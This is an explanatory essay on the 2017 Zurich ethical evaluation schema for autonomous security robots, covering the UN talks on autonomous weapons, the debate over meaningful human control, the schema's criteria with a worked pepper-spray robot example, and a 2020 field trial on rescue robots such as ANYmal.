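# The 2017 Zurich Evaluation Schema for Autonomous Security Robots and Markus Christen's Views on Human Control

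## What is the evaluation schema, and why was it written?

The Zurich evaluation schema is a three-step procedure for finding the ethical problems of an autonomous robotic system before a public body buys it. An autonomous robotic system is a machine that senses, computes, acts physically and communicates, and does some of this without human intervention. Christen, Burri and colleagues wrote the schema for the security sector, which they define as armed forces, law enforcement, and emergency response and rescue (*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, 2017). It covers rescue and surveillance robots as well as weapons, but not software agents or cyber weapons. The result is a list of issues that need further analysis or justification, without a verdict on whether the machine is acceptable.

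Markus Christen, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, led the project, with Raphael Salvi as research assistant. Four outside experts joined them. Thomas Burri, who teaches international law at the University of St. Gallen, concentrated on the law chapter. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force major and philosophy instructor at the Air Force Academy, worked on the security sector chapter. Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at Delft, worked on the technology and ethics chapters. John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University in California, also worked on ethics. The whole team reviewed and corrected the text.

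Armasuisse Science and Technology, the technology centre of the Swiss defence department, funded the work. The University of Zurich's project page, *Assessment of autonomous systems in time-critical situations with high uncertainty*, lists armasuisse and the Swiss Drone and Robotics Center as funders of work that has continued since 2017 through yearly extensions. The team searched the literature and held 21 interviews, mostly in the winter of 2016–17. The interviewees included the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Patrick Lin, a lawyer who had run weapon reviews for the US Navy, and an anonymous FBI agent. On 19 and 20 January 2017, the team discussed a first draft in Zurich with outside researchers, officials from the Swiss military and the defence and foreign ministries, and an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Nobody asked the participants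 to endorse the result, and Christen and colleagues warn against reading their attendance as approval.

The project had two aims. The first was to help procurement offices avoid systems that would cause ethical problems, political risk and damage to their reputation, or at least to spare them costly assessments of such systems. The second was to inform the international debate on autonomous weapons, especially at the United Nations in Geneva.

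### The law and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence already comes close. It detects a projectile and launches an interceptor if the flight path is that of an incoming rocket or mortar and points toward a residential area. A person may be able to abort the launch, but nobody has to approve it. Christen and colleagues see such systems as a reason to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They also make a ban harder to draft, since many weapons that armies already use lawfully have some autonomy.

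International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, permits some killing. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, such as combatants. Its rule of proportionality requires the damage from an attack to be reasonable in relation to the military gain. Both rules depend heavily on context, and a lawful target can become unlawful within seconds, for instance when a soldier signals surrender. Police work normally falls under human rights law, which permits killing only in exceptional circumstances, so the legal concerns there are even greater.

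Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review must reach a clear legal answer, and the schema supplements it with ethical questions. Modular robots make such reviews laborious. The ScanEagle, a surveillance drone, can carry 140 add-on payloads, some of them lethal. Experts the team interviewed said that under Swiss practice, a newly available lethal payload would require a new review of the entire system.

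No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons causing excessive suffering. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision, according to the Swiss weekly WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026). After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the member states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, with two sessions planned for 2017. The August session was cancelled for financial reasons, according to PAX's campaign paper *Keeping Control* (2017). The Zurich report, dated 1 November, came out shortly before the remaining session, scheduled for 13 to 17 November.

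Nine years of talks followed. In March 2026, Russia and the United States were still arguing that existing law was enough (Reuters, 2026). In September 2026, the negotiators agreed on which weapons they might regulate: systems that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a Peruvian draft then proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years and a finished protocol by 2028. On 21 November 2026, after a week of bargaining, the states agreed to draft an instrument within two years and to decide its legal form at the end. According to a summary relayed by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. The United States was among those opposed, and campaigners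 called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

Switzerland's position shifted during those years. In March 2017 the Social Democrat Galladé (2017), in *For an international prohibition of autonomous weapons*, asked the government to work for a ban. She argued that algorithms can never distinguish civilians with certainty and that nobody could be held responsible for their war crimes. The government rejected calls for a ban that year. According to Swissinfo's *Poll*, it first wanted to clarify what autonomy in weapons was desirable, acceptable or unacceptable. A procurement office would bring a similar question to the schema. The government proposed a "compliance-based" approach that started from existing law, and in 2019 it still preferred a political declaration to a treaty.

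By May 2024, Switzerland was backing an international instrument with two tiers (Switzerland 2024). The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unreliable or unpredictable, whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, or that otherwise cannot comply with the law. The second would restrict where and how armies use other autonomous weapons and impose duties to uphold human control. The foreign ministry's *Conventional weapons* (FDFA) adds to the prohibited list weapons whose consequences cannot be attributed to a responsible commander. In October 2025, *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025) supported opening negotiations. A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the 2026 conference. On its first evening, Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss diplomat whom Christen and Salvi had interviewed in December 2016, was circulating a compromise text that postponed the choice between a legal and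 a political commitment. The foreign ministry welcomed the result as significant progress but conceded that the main work lay ahead, according to the Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026).

### The arguments over autonomous weapons

Much of the case against these weapons begins with the need to distinguish fighters from civilians. In 2017 Christen and colleagues thought that in ten to fifteen years machines would probably still be unable to tell an insurgent with an AK-47 from a farmer with one. A machine that identifies fighters by their past behaviour might also fail to detect that one of them has just laid down his weapon.

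The report gives two replies. The first is to confine the weapons to places where the problem is easier, such as under water or in the air, or to tasks such as guarding a perimeter. Lin expected large-scale combat between robots to come first. The second, from Arkin, is that human soldiers behave worse than we would hope, and a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. He asks that the machine be at least as ethical as a human, and preferably more so. But nobody had built such a machine by 2017, and both Arkin and his fellow roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh doubted that anyone was close to programming ethics into one. The first reply seems stronger, though it doesn't address guerrilla wars, where the problem is worst and where, the report concedes, humans fail too.

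Another objection would apply even if machines recognized targets perfectly. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh told the team that machines lack emotion and practical wisdom, and cannot know what it means to kill because they cannot suffer or be threatened. In his view, only humans should make lethal decisions. Christen and colleagues note that this could mean two things. Delegating the decision may be risky, because a machine misses morally important facts, or it may be wrong in itself. Better engineering could address only the first concern. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a Nonproliferation eLearning teaching unit, gives a version of the second, arguing that an algorithm that targets people reduces them to data points and violates their dignity, even if they are all combatants.

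A case in Chapa's chapter gives the objection some force. In Afghanistan in 2012, a US Predator drone pilot watched an al-Qaeda leader for three weeks. Each day the man put a child on the back of his motorbike as a shield. When the ground commander asked for a strike, the pilot refused, even though he had been told it met every legal requirement. A machine built to apply the law of war would presumably have fired. The report adds, fairly, that it is unclear whether a user would want a weapon to depart from its instructions because of a moral intuition.

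Coeckelbergh would allow a machine to abort an attack on ethical grounds. The report argues in response that holding fire can also be wrong, for example when a lawful strike would stop enemy troops from shooting civilians. This raises the question of why a machine should be trusted when it might wrongly hold fire but not when it might wrongly attack. The objection weakens the claim about risk, but someone who thinks that killing by machine is wrong in itself can reply that the two mistakes are not alike.

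Another concern is the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine's decision causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The political theorist Heather Roff argues that an autonomous weapon acts as a new kind of combatant, but lacks intent and the freedom required for praise or blame. Blame for what happens in battle would therefore have to fall on the politicians who chose to go to war with such machines. Christen and colleagues reply that Roff's standard of free will may be too high even for human soldiers, in which case the argument would undermine just war theory in general. They call such arguments important but not yet conclusive.

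Unlike that reply, Arkin's identifies someone to hold responsible, namely whoever gave the system its target signature or wrote its orders. The machine's records might even make investigations easier. According to the law chapter, however, systems that learn can behave in ways that nobody could predict or, afterwards, fully explain, and then it is hard to establish that a particular person caused the harm. The report calls assigning responsibility to individuals in this way very controversial.

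One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, the demand that humans keep enough control over a system to be morally responsible for what it does. The British organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision, coined the phrase. It argues from the premises that a machine must not apply lethal force without human control and that pressing a fire button isn't enough to count as control. Article 36 (2016) listed further requirements, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. In November 2017 the organisation suggested in *Autonomous weapon systems* that national weapon reviews could check for such control, an idea close to the schema's own. Others read the phrase much more loosely, so that it could be enough for people to be justifiably confident that the weapon will do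 what its designers intended, with lawful results. On that reading, a weapon might be under control even if nobody supervises its individual attacks.

Supporters also argue that robots would keep soldiers and police officers out of danger. Critics respond that leaders who risk fewer of their own people may go to war more readily. The report takes both arguments seriously and adds that distance protects people less than one might expect. US researchers found depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress among drone crews at the same rate as among pilots flying combat missions, and civilians living under drones reported constant fear. This evidence, as the report acknowledges, comes from remotely piloted aircraft with little autonomy, so it applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy.

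Function creep, in which a system drifts into uses nobody designed it for, is a worry even for unarmed robots. Lin called it "a short hop from a nonlethal system to a lethal one" once a machine can identify targets. Vallor imagined a network that joined a lawfully piloted armed drone to a facial recognition system and reduced the pilot's judgement to a formality. In 2016 the Dallas police sent a robot carrying explosives against a sniper. Chapa argues that the likely legal defence is circular, because the police may use equipment they already have but may have it only if its use is justified. The reply is that some function creep does good, as when surveillance systems track poachers or find people dying of thirst near a border. The report offers no such defence of armed, highly autonomous drones in everyday policing and calls the prospect intolerable.

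Finally, some lawyers hold that existing humanitarian law is enough. They argue that a weapon that obeys it is justified, and that a ban would only forfeit influence over the states that build such weapons anyway. Opponents reply that a lawful weapon can still be immoral, and that the responsibility gap may expose a flaw in the law itself. Lin raised a practical problem for both camps: inspectors can visit a nuclear plant but can hardly inspect every company that develops robots or AI.

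The six authors state that not all of them endorse the argument for meaningful human control. Some had already published their own views. The report cites earlier work by Sullins, for example, among the proposals for building ethical sensitivity into weapons. The authors agree that anyone buying or using a lethal autonomous system should discuss openly who would answer for its actions.

The law chapter considered a strong ban unlikely and limits on specific uses more likely, and the two-tier proposals have since moved in that direction. It also said that, given the state of the technology in 2017, regulation was probably less urgent than it had been for land mines. That judgement has held up poorly. By November 2026, WOZ was describing combat drones that dive onto targets they have detected themselves, and a US attack on Iran in which AI helped to select about a thousand targets in the first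 24 hours.

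## How does the schema assess a robot, step by step?

An evaluator using the schema first decides whether the machine is an autonomous robotic system, then whether its design includes a capacity to harm, and finally how well it meets a list of ethical criteria. The first two decisions determine whether 29, 37 or no criteria apply.

### Step 1: Is it an autonomous robotic system?

The evaluator first checks that the machine can sense, compute, act physically and communicate, for instance by accepting orders or reporting its own state. Rudimentary abilities are enough, but the schema does not cover a machine that lacks any of the four.

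The evaluator then rates the machine's autonomy as low, medium or high on five dimensions:

- Autarchy is independence from outside energy. A machine that stops when its tank is empty rates low, and one that can actively seek new energy rates high.
- Independence from human control is low if an operator controls everything except simple automated responses. It is high if the machine works at a distance and without interference for much of its operating time.
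- Interaction with the environment ranges from simple signalling to acting in unstructured surroundings.
- Learning is high if people can explain what the machine has learned only with great effort.
- Mobility is low for a machine that somebody has to carry and high for one that copes with varied and partly unforeseeable terrain.

One "high" rating brings a system into scope, and five "low" ratings exclude it. The evaluator decides all other cases individually, and Christen and colleagues recommend applying the schema when in doubt.

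The schema uses the landmine to distinguish automation from autonomy. A mine explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near, which the schema treats as a simple automated response. The soldier makes the important decision, where to lay the mine, so it rates low on independence from human control. The schema also doesn't count a mine as a robot, presumably because it can't take orders or report its state.

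On its own, the point about the soldier's choice would also exclude missile defence batteries, since a crew chooses where to put them and when to switch them on. Mines differ from these batteries in how much the machine works out between activation and firing. An Iron Dome battery calculates where a rocket is heading, while a mine only detects that something is there. Exclusion does not make a weapon acceptable, and mines have an "abysmal record" under the rules of distinction and proportionality, according to the report.

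According to the report, the schema does not concern tools under complete human control. But one "high" rating is enough to bring a machine within scope, and the mobility rating depends only on whether the machine can move itself, whoever is steering. A remote-controlled bomb disposal robot that can cross rubble therefore seems to rate high and fall within scope, even if it makes no decisions itself. This error is probably harmless, since it takes some of the evaluator's time but doesn't exclude any dangerous machine.

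### Step 2: Does its design include a capacity to harm?

Four questions follow, each with the possible answers "no", "unclear" and "yes":

- Does the system carry a kinetic weapon, such as a gun or explosives, or could someone add one effortlessly?
- Does it have a tool that can damage the human senses or nervous system, even temporarily, such as a blinding laser or a hazardous gas?
- Did its makers explicitly design it to terrify people?
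- Does it have any other destructive tool, such as a microwave weapon or a chemical agent?

Four "no" answers mean that only criteria set A applies. Otherwise the evaluator adds criteria set B.

A robot can count as intended to harm even if harm isn't its main purpose. One that only startles someone doesn't count, unless its makers wanted it to startle people. A protective shield may count if it unfolds fast enough to injure an attacker. The evaluator leaves out misuse that nobody could reasonably foresee, such as a hacker driving an autonomous truck into pedestrians. But intention here includes a kind of recklessness, so the more foreseeable an accident is, and the more the makers ignore reasonable precautions, the more the machine counts as intended to harm.

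The evaluation also depends on context, because the law restricts intentional harm more strictly in civilian life than in war. If an army passes a robot on to the police, or the reverse, the new owner has to repeat the whole evaluation.

### Step 3: The criteria

Set A applies to every system in scope, armed or not.

| Group | Criteria in set A |
|---|---|
| Physical characteristics (2) | appearance; physical safeguards |
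| Behaviour (11) | autarchy; behaviour recorder; deception; dilemma behaviour; general safety feature testing; predictability; public information; respectful behaviour; responsibility attribution; robot-user interface; safeguards against errors by interaction partners |
| Interaction with the operator (7) | capacity to override wrong system decisions; control of the degree of autonomy; distribution of control; ethical decision framing; operator training; safeguards against operator errors; training data |
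| Deployment conditions (4) | effects on the general population; emergent properties; environmental effects; untrained people in the area |
| Other (5) | cybersecurity; dual use management; misuse prevention; personal data management; risk of severe accidents |

Each criterion comes with a core question, advice on how to answer it, a rule for its weight and a description of each colour rating. Green means that the system meets the criterion reliably enough, judged by the best method currently available. Amber means that there is considerable doubt, or too much uncertainty for a credible rating. Red means that the system fails or is too unreliable. Grey means that the criterion doesn't apply and is left out of the assessment. The weight is low, medium or high, depending on how much the criterion matters for that robot. Christen and colleagues expect the physical and operator criteria to be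 fairly easy to apply, and the behaviour and deployment criteria to be harder, especially if the software learns.

The capacity to override wrong system decisions is a good example. It concerns whether the machine can take control from its operator without consent, and whether the operator can regain control when the machine makes a mistake. Its weight rises with the number of people who can influence the machine, because it becomes harder to tell a colleague's command from the machine's own. A machine that can take control rates green if it always informs the operator and always lets them take over again. It rates amber if operators can always regain control but don't always learn that the machine has acted against them, and red if they can't regain control. A machine that can't take control at all rates grey. A US B-2 bomber that crashed on take-off in 2008 would presumably rate red, because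 its computer wrongly registered a nosedive and pitched the nose up 30 degrees, and the pilots neither knew of the command nor could override it.

Ethical decision framing concerns how a machine shapes its operator's choices by selecting what the operator sees. The criterion covers whether operators can learn to understand this influence and still decide well. It carries more weight the more the machine edits or classifies its sensor data for people who choose targets. A green rating requires clear data and operators who know about the framing. A machine that marks possible targets automatically, or strips out context, rates amber. If the machine chooses the targets and a human can only veto them, the rating is red. If the machine plays no part in choosing targets, the rating is grey. By this standard, Iron Dome appears to rate red because its crew can at most abort a launch.

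The criterion on dilemma behaviour is more likely to apply to rescue robots. It covers whether the robot will face choices in which every option, including doing nothing, probably causes harm, such as which of two disaster areas to search first, and whether it has a justified way of choosing. The criterion's weight depends on how often such choices arise and how serious their consequences are. A robot is rated green if it can to some degree foresee dilemmas and alert its operators, and if it decides as a trained professional would when it must act alone. It is rated amber if it stops when it meets a dilemma, which could mean that two victims die where it might have saved one. It is rated red if its decisions contradict professional practice or if nobody can predict or understand them. The criterion is grey if dilemmas are unlikely.

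Set B adds eight criteria for systems with a capacity to harm:

- *Degree of lethality*: do the maker and the buyer mean the system to kill?
- *Constraining the system in time and space*: can its users limit where and when it uses force?
- *Lawfulness of behaviour more generally*: does a human supervise or control every decision that requires a judgement of proportionality?
- *Targeting*: does the system distinguish lawful from unlawful targets in a reliable, transparent and controllable way?
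- *Bias prevention in target identification*: have its makers dealt with racial, gender and other biases?
- *Expansion of harming mission possibilities*: how easily could someone use it to harm in ways beyond its original purpose?
- *Type of war theatre*: will it fight in the air, at sea, under water, in space or on land?
- *Public opinion*: has there been a serious public debate about its ethics?

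The schema's lawfulness criterion requires human control, which is a disputed requirement in the wider debate about autonomous weapons. A machine that judged proportionality perfectly would still rate red if no human controlled the judgement. However, not all six authors endorse the general argument for human control.

Finally, the evaluator counts the colours separately for each set. No number of red ratings makes a system impermissible. But the more amber and red ratings it receives, the stronger the buyer's reasons for using it must be, which Christen and colleagues call "justificatory pressure". The schema stops short of a verdict partly because the principles behind the criteria are abstract and often insensitive to context, and partly because the buyer must also weigh cost, law and technology. If a missile defence system is rated red on decision framing, for example, the evaluator establishes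 only that the crew must justify using it. The crew might point out that nobody could approve each interception in time.

### A constructed example: the depot guard robot

Christen and colleagues briefly mention a guard robot that may use force after an intruder has ignored several warnings. In this invented version, a civil protection agency wants a wheeled robot to patrol a fenced equipment depot at night. The robot uses cameras to recognize people, sounds a siren and gives three spoken warnings. If the person stays, it uses pepper spray. A guard in a control room can stop the robot, but it doesn't need the guard's permission to act. Similar machines controlled by people already exist. According to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026), schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia were to get pepper-spray drones flown by remote pilots.

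The robot has all four capacities assessed in step 1. It rates medium on three: autarchy, because it can drive back to its charger; interaction and mobility, because the depot is a structured place; and learning, because its makers trained and tested the software before delivery. It rates high on independence from human control because it patrols all night without instructions, and this high rating alone brings it into the schema's scope.

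In step 2, the answer to the question about kinetic weapons is no. The answer to the question about the senses is yes, because pepper spray can temporarily blind people. It is unclear whether the siren is meant to terrify people. The spray might also count as a chemical agent under the last question, but one "yes" is enough to add set B.

| Criterion in set B | Invented facts | Weight | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
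| Degree of lethality | Maker and buyer intend no deaths; tests took place only outdoors, but the depot has closed sheds | High | Red |
| Constraint in time and space | The spray works only inside the fence and at night; tests found no errors, and the agency will use both limits | Medium | Green |
| Lawfulness of behaviour | Each use requires a judgement of proportionality, but the robot can spray without approval | High | Red |
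| Targeting | Nobody knows how it treats children or people who can't hear the warnings | High | Amber |
| Bias prevention | The maker tested for racial bias, but nobody will monitor the robot in service | High | Amber |
| Expansion of missions | Staff can redraw the map in minutes and send the robot to a demonstration | Medium | Red |
| Type of war theatre | No military combat | – | Grey |
| Public opinion | No debate has taken place | – | Grey |

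The pepper-spray robot rates red on lethality because a "non-lethal" system rates green only if suitable tests have shown that deaths are extremely unlikely, and outdoor tests reveal little about a closed shed. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 31 studies of tear gas and pepper spray. It found two deaths and 58 permanent disabilities among 5,131 injured people, and identified large doses in enclosed spaces as one factor in severe injuries. These figures combine different chemicals and delivery methods, so they don't give a death rate for this robot, but the finding about enclosed spaces is a reason for its maker to test in the sheds.

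Set B has one green, two ambers, three reds and two greys. A full assessment would add 29 ratings from set A. The agency could try to justify the reds or have the maker remove them. Lawfulness would turn green if the robot had to wait for the guard's approval before each use. Lethality would turn green after successful tests in the sheds, and the expansion of missions would turn green if staff couldn't easily change the map. That would leave four greens and two ambers, and the agency would have much less to justify.

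### Gaps and contradictions in the schema

If the agency drops the spray and keeps the siren, step 2 gives three "no" answers and one "unclear". According to the main text, set B applies unless all four answers are "no", so the evaluator would still need all 37 criteria. The form at the end of Part 1 calls for a case-by-case decision instead, so a procurement officer who works from the form could skip set B where the text requires it. The report doesn't resolve this discrepancy, but the text's stricter rule seems safer.

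Another weakness of the form is that its totals count only colours, even though it has boxes for the weights. A red on lethality counts the same as a red on public opinion, although the report considers lethality at least as important as any other question and public opinion merely supplementary. Christen and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the schema is "not a decision algorithm" and has no threshold for rejection. However, they also write that the number of green, amber and red ratings indicates how much justification a system needs, which encourages buyers to compare totals. A count of the reds at each weight would be more informative. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021), which one of the schema's authors co-wrote, describes plans to revise the weights to better reflect the probability of harm.

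The descriptions for lethality are themselves faulty. Green requires the maker to claim that the system is non-lethal and the buyer to intend non-lethal use, so a system meant to kill can get amber at best, however well it works. That may be deliberate, since any such weapon arguably needs justification. But amber also requires tests showing that *unintended* deaths are extremely unlikely, and red covers only mismatches between design and intended use, or poorly tested non-lethal systems. If the maker and buyer both intend a weapon to kill people but it hasn't been tested adequately, it fits none of the four colours. A well-tested system that the maker designed to be non-lethal but the buyer wants for killing fits both amber and red.

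Emergent properties, which concern unexpected behaviour when several systems interact, have a similar gap. Red is only for systems that nobody has tested together, and amber is for unexpected behaviour of limited scope, duration or impact. A system whose tests revealed serious and lasting problems matches neither. In both cases an evaluator could fall back on the general definition of red, which covers any failure to meet a criterion. That is probably what the authors would want, though the specific descriptions don't refer to the general definition.

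The criterion on the type of war theatre rates air and undersea green, sea and space amber, and land always red. The reasoning is that land has many civilians and that fighters are hardest for machines to recognize there. This is sensible as a generalization, but a sentry gun in a closed border zone gets the same red as a robot in a crowded city. The criterion on targeting already covers a machine's ability to tell people apart, so a land weapon that does this badly gets two reds for one weakness. A weapon that does it well still gets a red for operating on land. Christen and colleagues stress that ratings are not permanent and that criteria may lose importance as technology changes. But this rating depends on the place and not on the machine's performance, so better technology wouldn't change it unless someone also rewrote the criterion.

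The open list of criteria is a better answer to the lack of a bias criterion in set A. The report warns of a security robot that disproportionately follows and harasses people of colour, and of a rescue robot that favours wealthy neighbourhoods. Neither needs a weapon, so an evaluator might never reach set B, which contains the only criterion on bias. That criterion's weighting rule even names surveillance as a case where bias matters. Since the authors invite additions, an evaluator can apply the criterion to unarmed systems as well.

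The schema's treatment of public debate is harder to defend. A biased or unrepresentative debate is rated red, but having no debate at all is rated grey and left out of the assessment. An army that keeps its weapon secret therefore does better than one that consults the public badly. The criterion has low importance, which limits the effect, and Christen and colleagues rightly note that public approval can't replace an ethical assessment. But elsewhere grey usually means that a problem can't arise, for example because a machine stores no personal data. Amber would suit a missing debate better, since its general definition already covers cases where nobody can tell whether a system meets the criterion.

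## What happened when the schema was applied to real robots?

In July 2020, Burri and his St. Gallen colleague Daniel Trusilo used the schema to assess four prototype robots. They describe the trial in *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice*. The robots were taking part in a Swiss exercise called ARCHE, at a site where human rescue teams train among collapsed structures, fires and floods:

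- ANYmal, a four-legged robot that explores underground spaces
- Mobula, a fixed-wing drone that intercepts other drones with a net gun
- Armano, a 13-tonne excavator that digs trenches and builds walls
- RAD Copter, a quadcopter that searches enclosed structures for radioactive material

The two researchers watched each robot at work and then interviewed the leader of its team, using the schema's core questions as a guide. All four robots had at least one "high" rating for autonomy and so fell within scope, so the trial couldn't test whether step 1 excludes the right machines. Criteria set B applied only to Mobula, because of its net gun. The excavator could crush a person, but nobody had designed it to do harm, so only set A applied to it.

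### The findings on ANYmal

ANYmal was the most advanced of the four. It could explore unknown spaces for about an hour without human input before it had to recharge. It learned from experience during training but not during operation. Its developers, the CERBERUS team, had built it to work with other walking and flying robots in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The team won the $2 million first prize in September 2021.

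ANYmal received an amber rating on dual use, with medium weight. The team hadn't addressed the issue, but it also hadn't built the robot so that someone could easily add a weapon, which would have meant a red rating. ANYmal received a red rating on misuse prevention, also with medium weight, because nothing in its design would stop an army from sending it, even unarmed, into a tunnel to look for enemy fighters instead of disaster victims.

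Whether military use of ANYmal would be misuse depends on whose purpose counts. DARPA, the organiser, wanted new ways to search underground "during time-sensitive combat operations or disaster response scenarios", so it had military use in mind from the start. Trusilo and Burri ask whether a design feature could keep ANYmal out of combat, but they don't propose one. Such a feature is hard to imagine, because the abilities a robot needs to find survivors in the dark would also help it find soldiers.

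Trusilo and Burri were also concerned about emergent properties. They expected new behaviour to arise when ANYmal and its partner robots merge their data to explore and map together. This matters little in a competition, but in a real rescue it could endanger the people the robots are looking for.

All four teams had neglected appearance and cybersecurity. ANYmal's wireless link was vulnerable to hacking, and its team hadn't encrypted it because an attack on a competition entry seemed unlikely. The team also hadn't considered how the robot would look to someone trapped under rubble who had never encountered one. The team leaders said they would deal with such matters later. This is understandable, and the cybersecurity criterion is strict for prototypes anyway, because any system without security certification rates red unless certification is under way. But Trusilo and Burri warn that these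 features may be harder to add once the design is settled.

### The lessons of the trial

Since any of the four robots could hurt someone if misused, Trusilo and Burri question the division between sets A and B and suggest that it may be worth applying all 37 criteria to every robot. This would add little work, since a rescue robot would rate grey on lethality and targeting, and rating it on bias and the expansion of missions might reveal something useful.

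They also found no obvious time for an ethical review. The Article 36 review settles the timing for weapons, but no such rule exists for ethical reviews of other machines. Developers can still change the design after an early review, but the ratings may soon be out of date. Ratings of a finished product will last longer, but changes will be more expensive.

It was also difficult to say where a robot begins and ends. Part of its software may run on a remote computer, and the schema has no good way to assess that part. The hardware consists of autonomous and non-autonomous components that the owner can exchange. If someone mounts a human-operated gun on a self-flying drone, the drone's autonomous functions stay the same, but its ethical problems change completely.

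The developers knew little about the policy debate and were counting on governments to set legal limits. They were also poorly placed to see how a capability such as underground search could help soldiers clear buildings. Trusilo and Burri therefore think the conversations may have been the most important result of the trial, even if nobody can measure their effect. That is plausible, but they don't report that any team changed its design afterwards.

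Getting access to the robots took a lot of time and energy because developers of advanced security systems are reluctant to discuss them. The robots that most need an outside assessment are therefore probably the least likely to get one. A procurement office is better placed than a university to get access because it can make access a condition of the purchase.

### How much the trial proves

The trial shows that evaluators can use the schema to identify specific problems in working prototypes. It is much weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable, because Burri was applying a schema he had helped write, armasuisse and the Swiss Drone and Robotics Center partly funded the study, and much of the information came from the leaders of the teams being assessed.

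The assessments depend partly on the evaluator's judgment, and no independent rater repeated them. ANYmal, for example, was rated red for misuse. Christen and colleagues say the weight of this criterion should rise with the likelihood of misuse and the seriousness of its consequences. Trusilo and Burri judged misuse likely but chose a medium weight, and another evaluator could reasonably have chosen a high one.

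The trial also had no comparison group, so an ordinary conversation with the engineers might have raised the same concerns. The schema is meant for procurement offices, but the trial involved researchers and developers. Nobody had to decide whether to buy a robot, or to justify buying one despite its red ratings. A better test would have two procurement officers rate the same robot separately and then compare their results.

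### Later work and official use

The schema excluded systems that consist only of software. Burri and Trusilo (2021) discussed these "disembodied" systems in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a book on autonomous cyber capabilities. In their account of the robot trial, which cites this chapter, they still say that the schema doesn't transfer easily to pure software.

Three years later, Burri, Christen, Trusilo and Juliane Beck drew on their years of research in the security sector in *Eight Recommendations for Ethical and Legal Assessments of Robotic Systems* (2024). The paper is written for developers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers. It argues that when technology moves faster than the debate about norms, people who work with robots should practise pragmatic applied ethics. In this approach, they avoid high politics at first, gain experience with actual machines, and then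 use that experience to advance the wider debate.

The 2020 trial supports part of this argument, since its findings about ANYmal are more concrete than most of what diplomats had to work with. But the developers were waiting for governments to tell them what was allowed, so experience from assessments can help only if it reaches governments and they act on it. Four prototypes are also a small basis for general norms, and Trusilo and Burri say their method doesn't yield rules for all autonomous systems.

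The Swiss defence department has remained interested in the schema. Belser and Kipfer (2021), in *Spiel mir den Code vom Tod*, reported that the department's Drone and Robotics Center was developing the 37-criteria schema with the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen. They say the aim is a better-informed discussion of ethical risks. The University of Zurich likewise describes the continuing project as research into the effects of automating ethical decisions, and doesn't mention purchasing. As of 2026, there seems to be no public evidence that a Swiss procurement office has used the schema to assess a robot it was considering buying, though such assessments could be confidential.

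### Two other tools

Trusilo and Burri plan to revise the weights so that the schema's results fit the tables risk managers already use, which combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. This would make the results more familiar to armies and companies, but it is hard to see how anyone would estimate the probabilities for a prototype that has never left the test site.

A German proposal had already gone further and reduced each weapon to a single number. Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, rated weapons from 1 to 10 on fourteen characteristics, including range, speed, kill radius and encryption. Higher ratings mean more risk. The formula adds up the ratings and gives extra weight to the three that matter most for autonomy:

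score = sum of all 14 ratings + *n* × (*H* + *E* + *M*)

Here *H* stands for the lack of human control, *E* for the ability to find a way through the environment, and *M* for the ability to carry out abstract orders. With *n* set to 1, these three count double and the highest possible score is 170. Dickow and colleagues scored eleven cases and suggested that anything at or above 50 percent of the maximum deserved a closer look, a threshold they called "as simple as it is arbitrary". Only three cases, all hypothetical, reached it: a stealthy combat drone, a flying robot insect and a swarm of such insects.

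A more serious problem is that low ratings can hide high ones. A weapon could rate 10 on all three autonomy characteristics but no more than 2 on the other eleven, because it is slow, has a short range and uses good encryption. It would score at most 82 points, or 48 percent, even though no human could interfere with it. In the Zurich schema, a red for human control remains visible no matter how many other criteria are green. But the German score makes it easy to compare many weapons, which the schema does badly.

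CNA's *Checklist Advances the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a much longer tool. In 2022 this US research organisation published 565 questions for developers and commanders to answer before they develop or deploy an autonomous system. The questions include whether the system can recognize a Red Cross or Red Crescent symbol, and whether it can abort its mission and return to base, or destroy itself, if it loses contact with its commanders. If an answer points to a higher risk, the decision-maker has to find an alternative, reduce the risk or decide whether to take responsibility for it.

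These questions are more specific than the schema's. For example, the schema's targeting criterion covers the recognition of lawful targets in general but doesn't mention the Red Cross, so the evaluator has to think of it. The CNA process also specifies what should happen after a bad answer, whereas the schema leaves the justification to the buyer. But 565 questions would be a lot to ask the leader of a small prototype team, and many concern military operations, so the list would be less suitable for a rescue service.

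### Robots steered by language models

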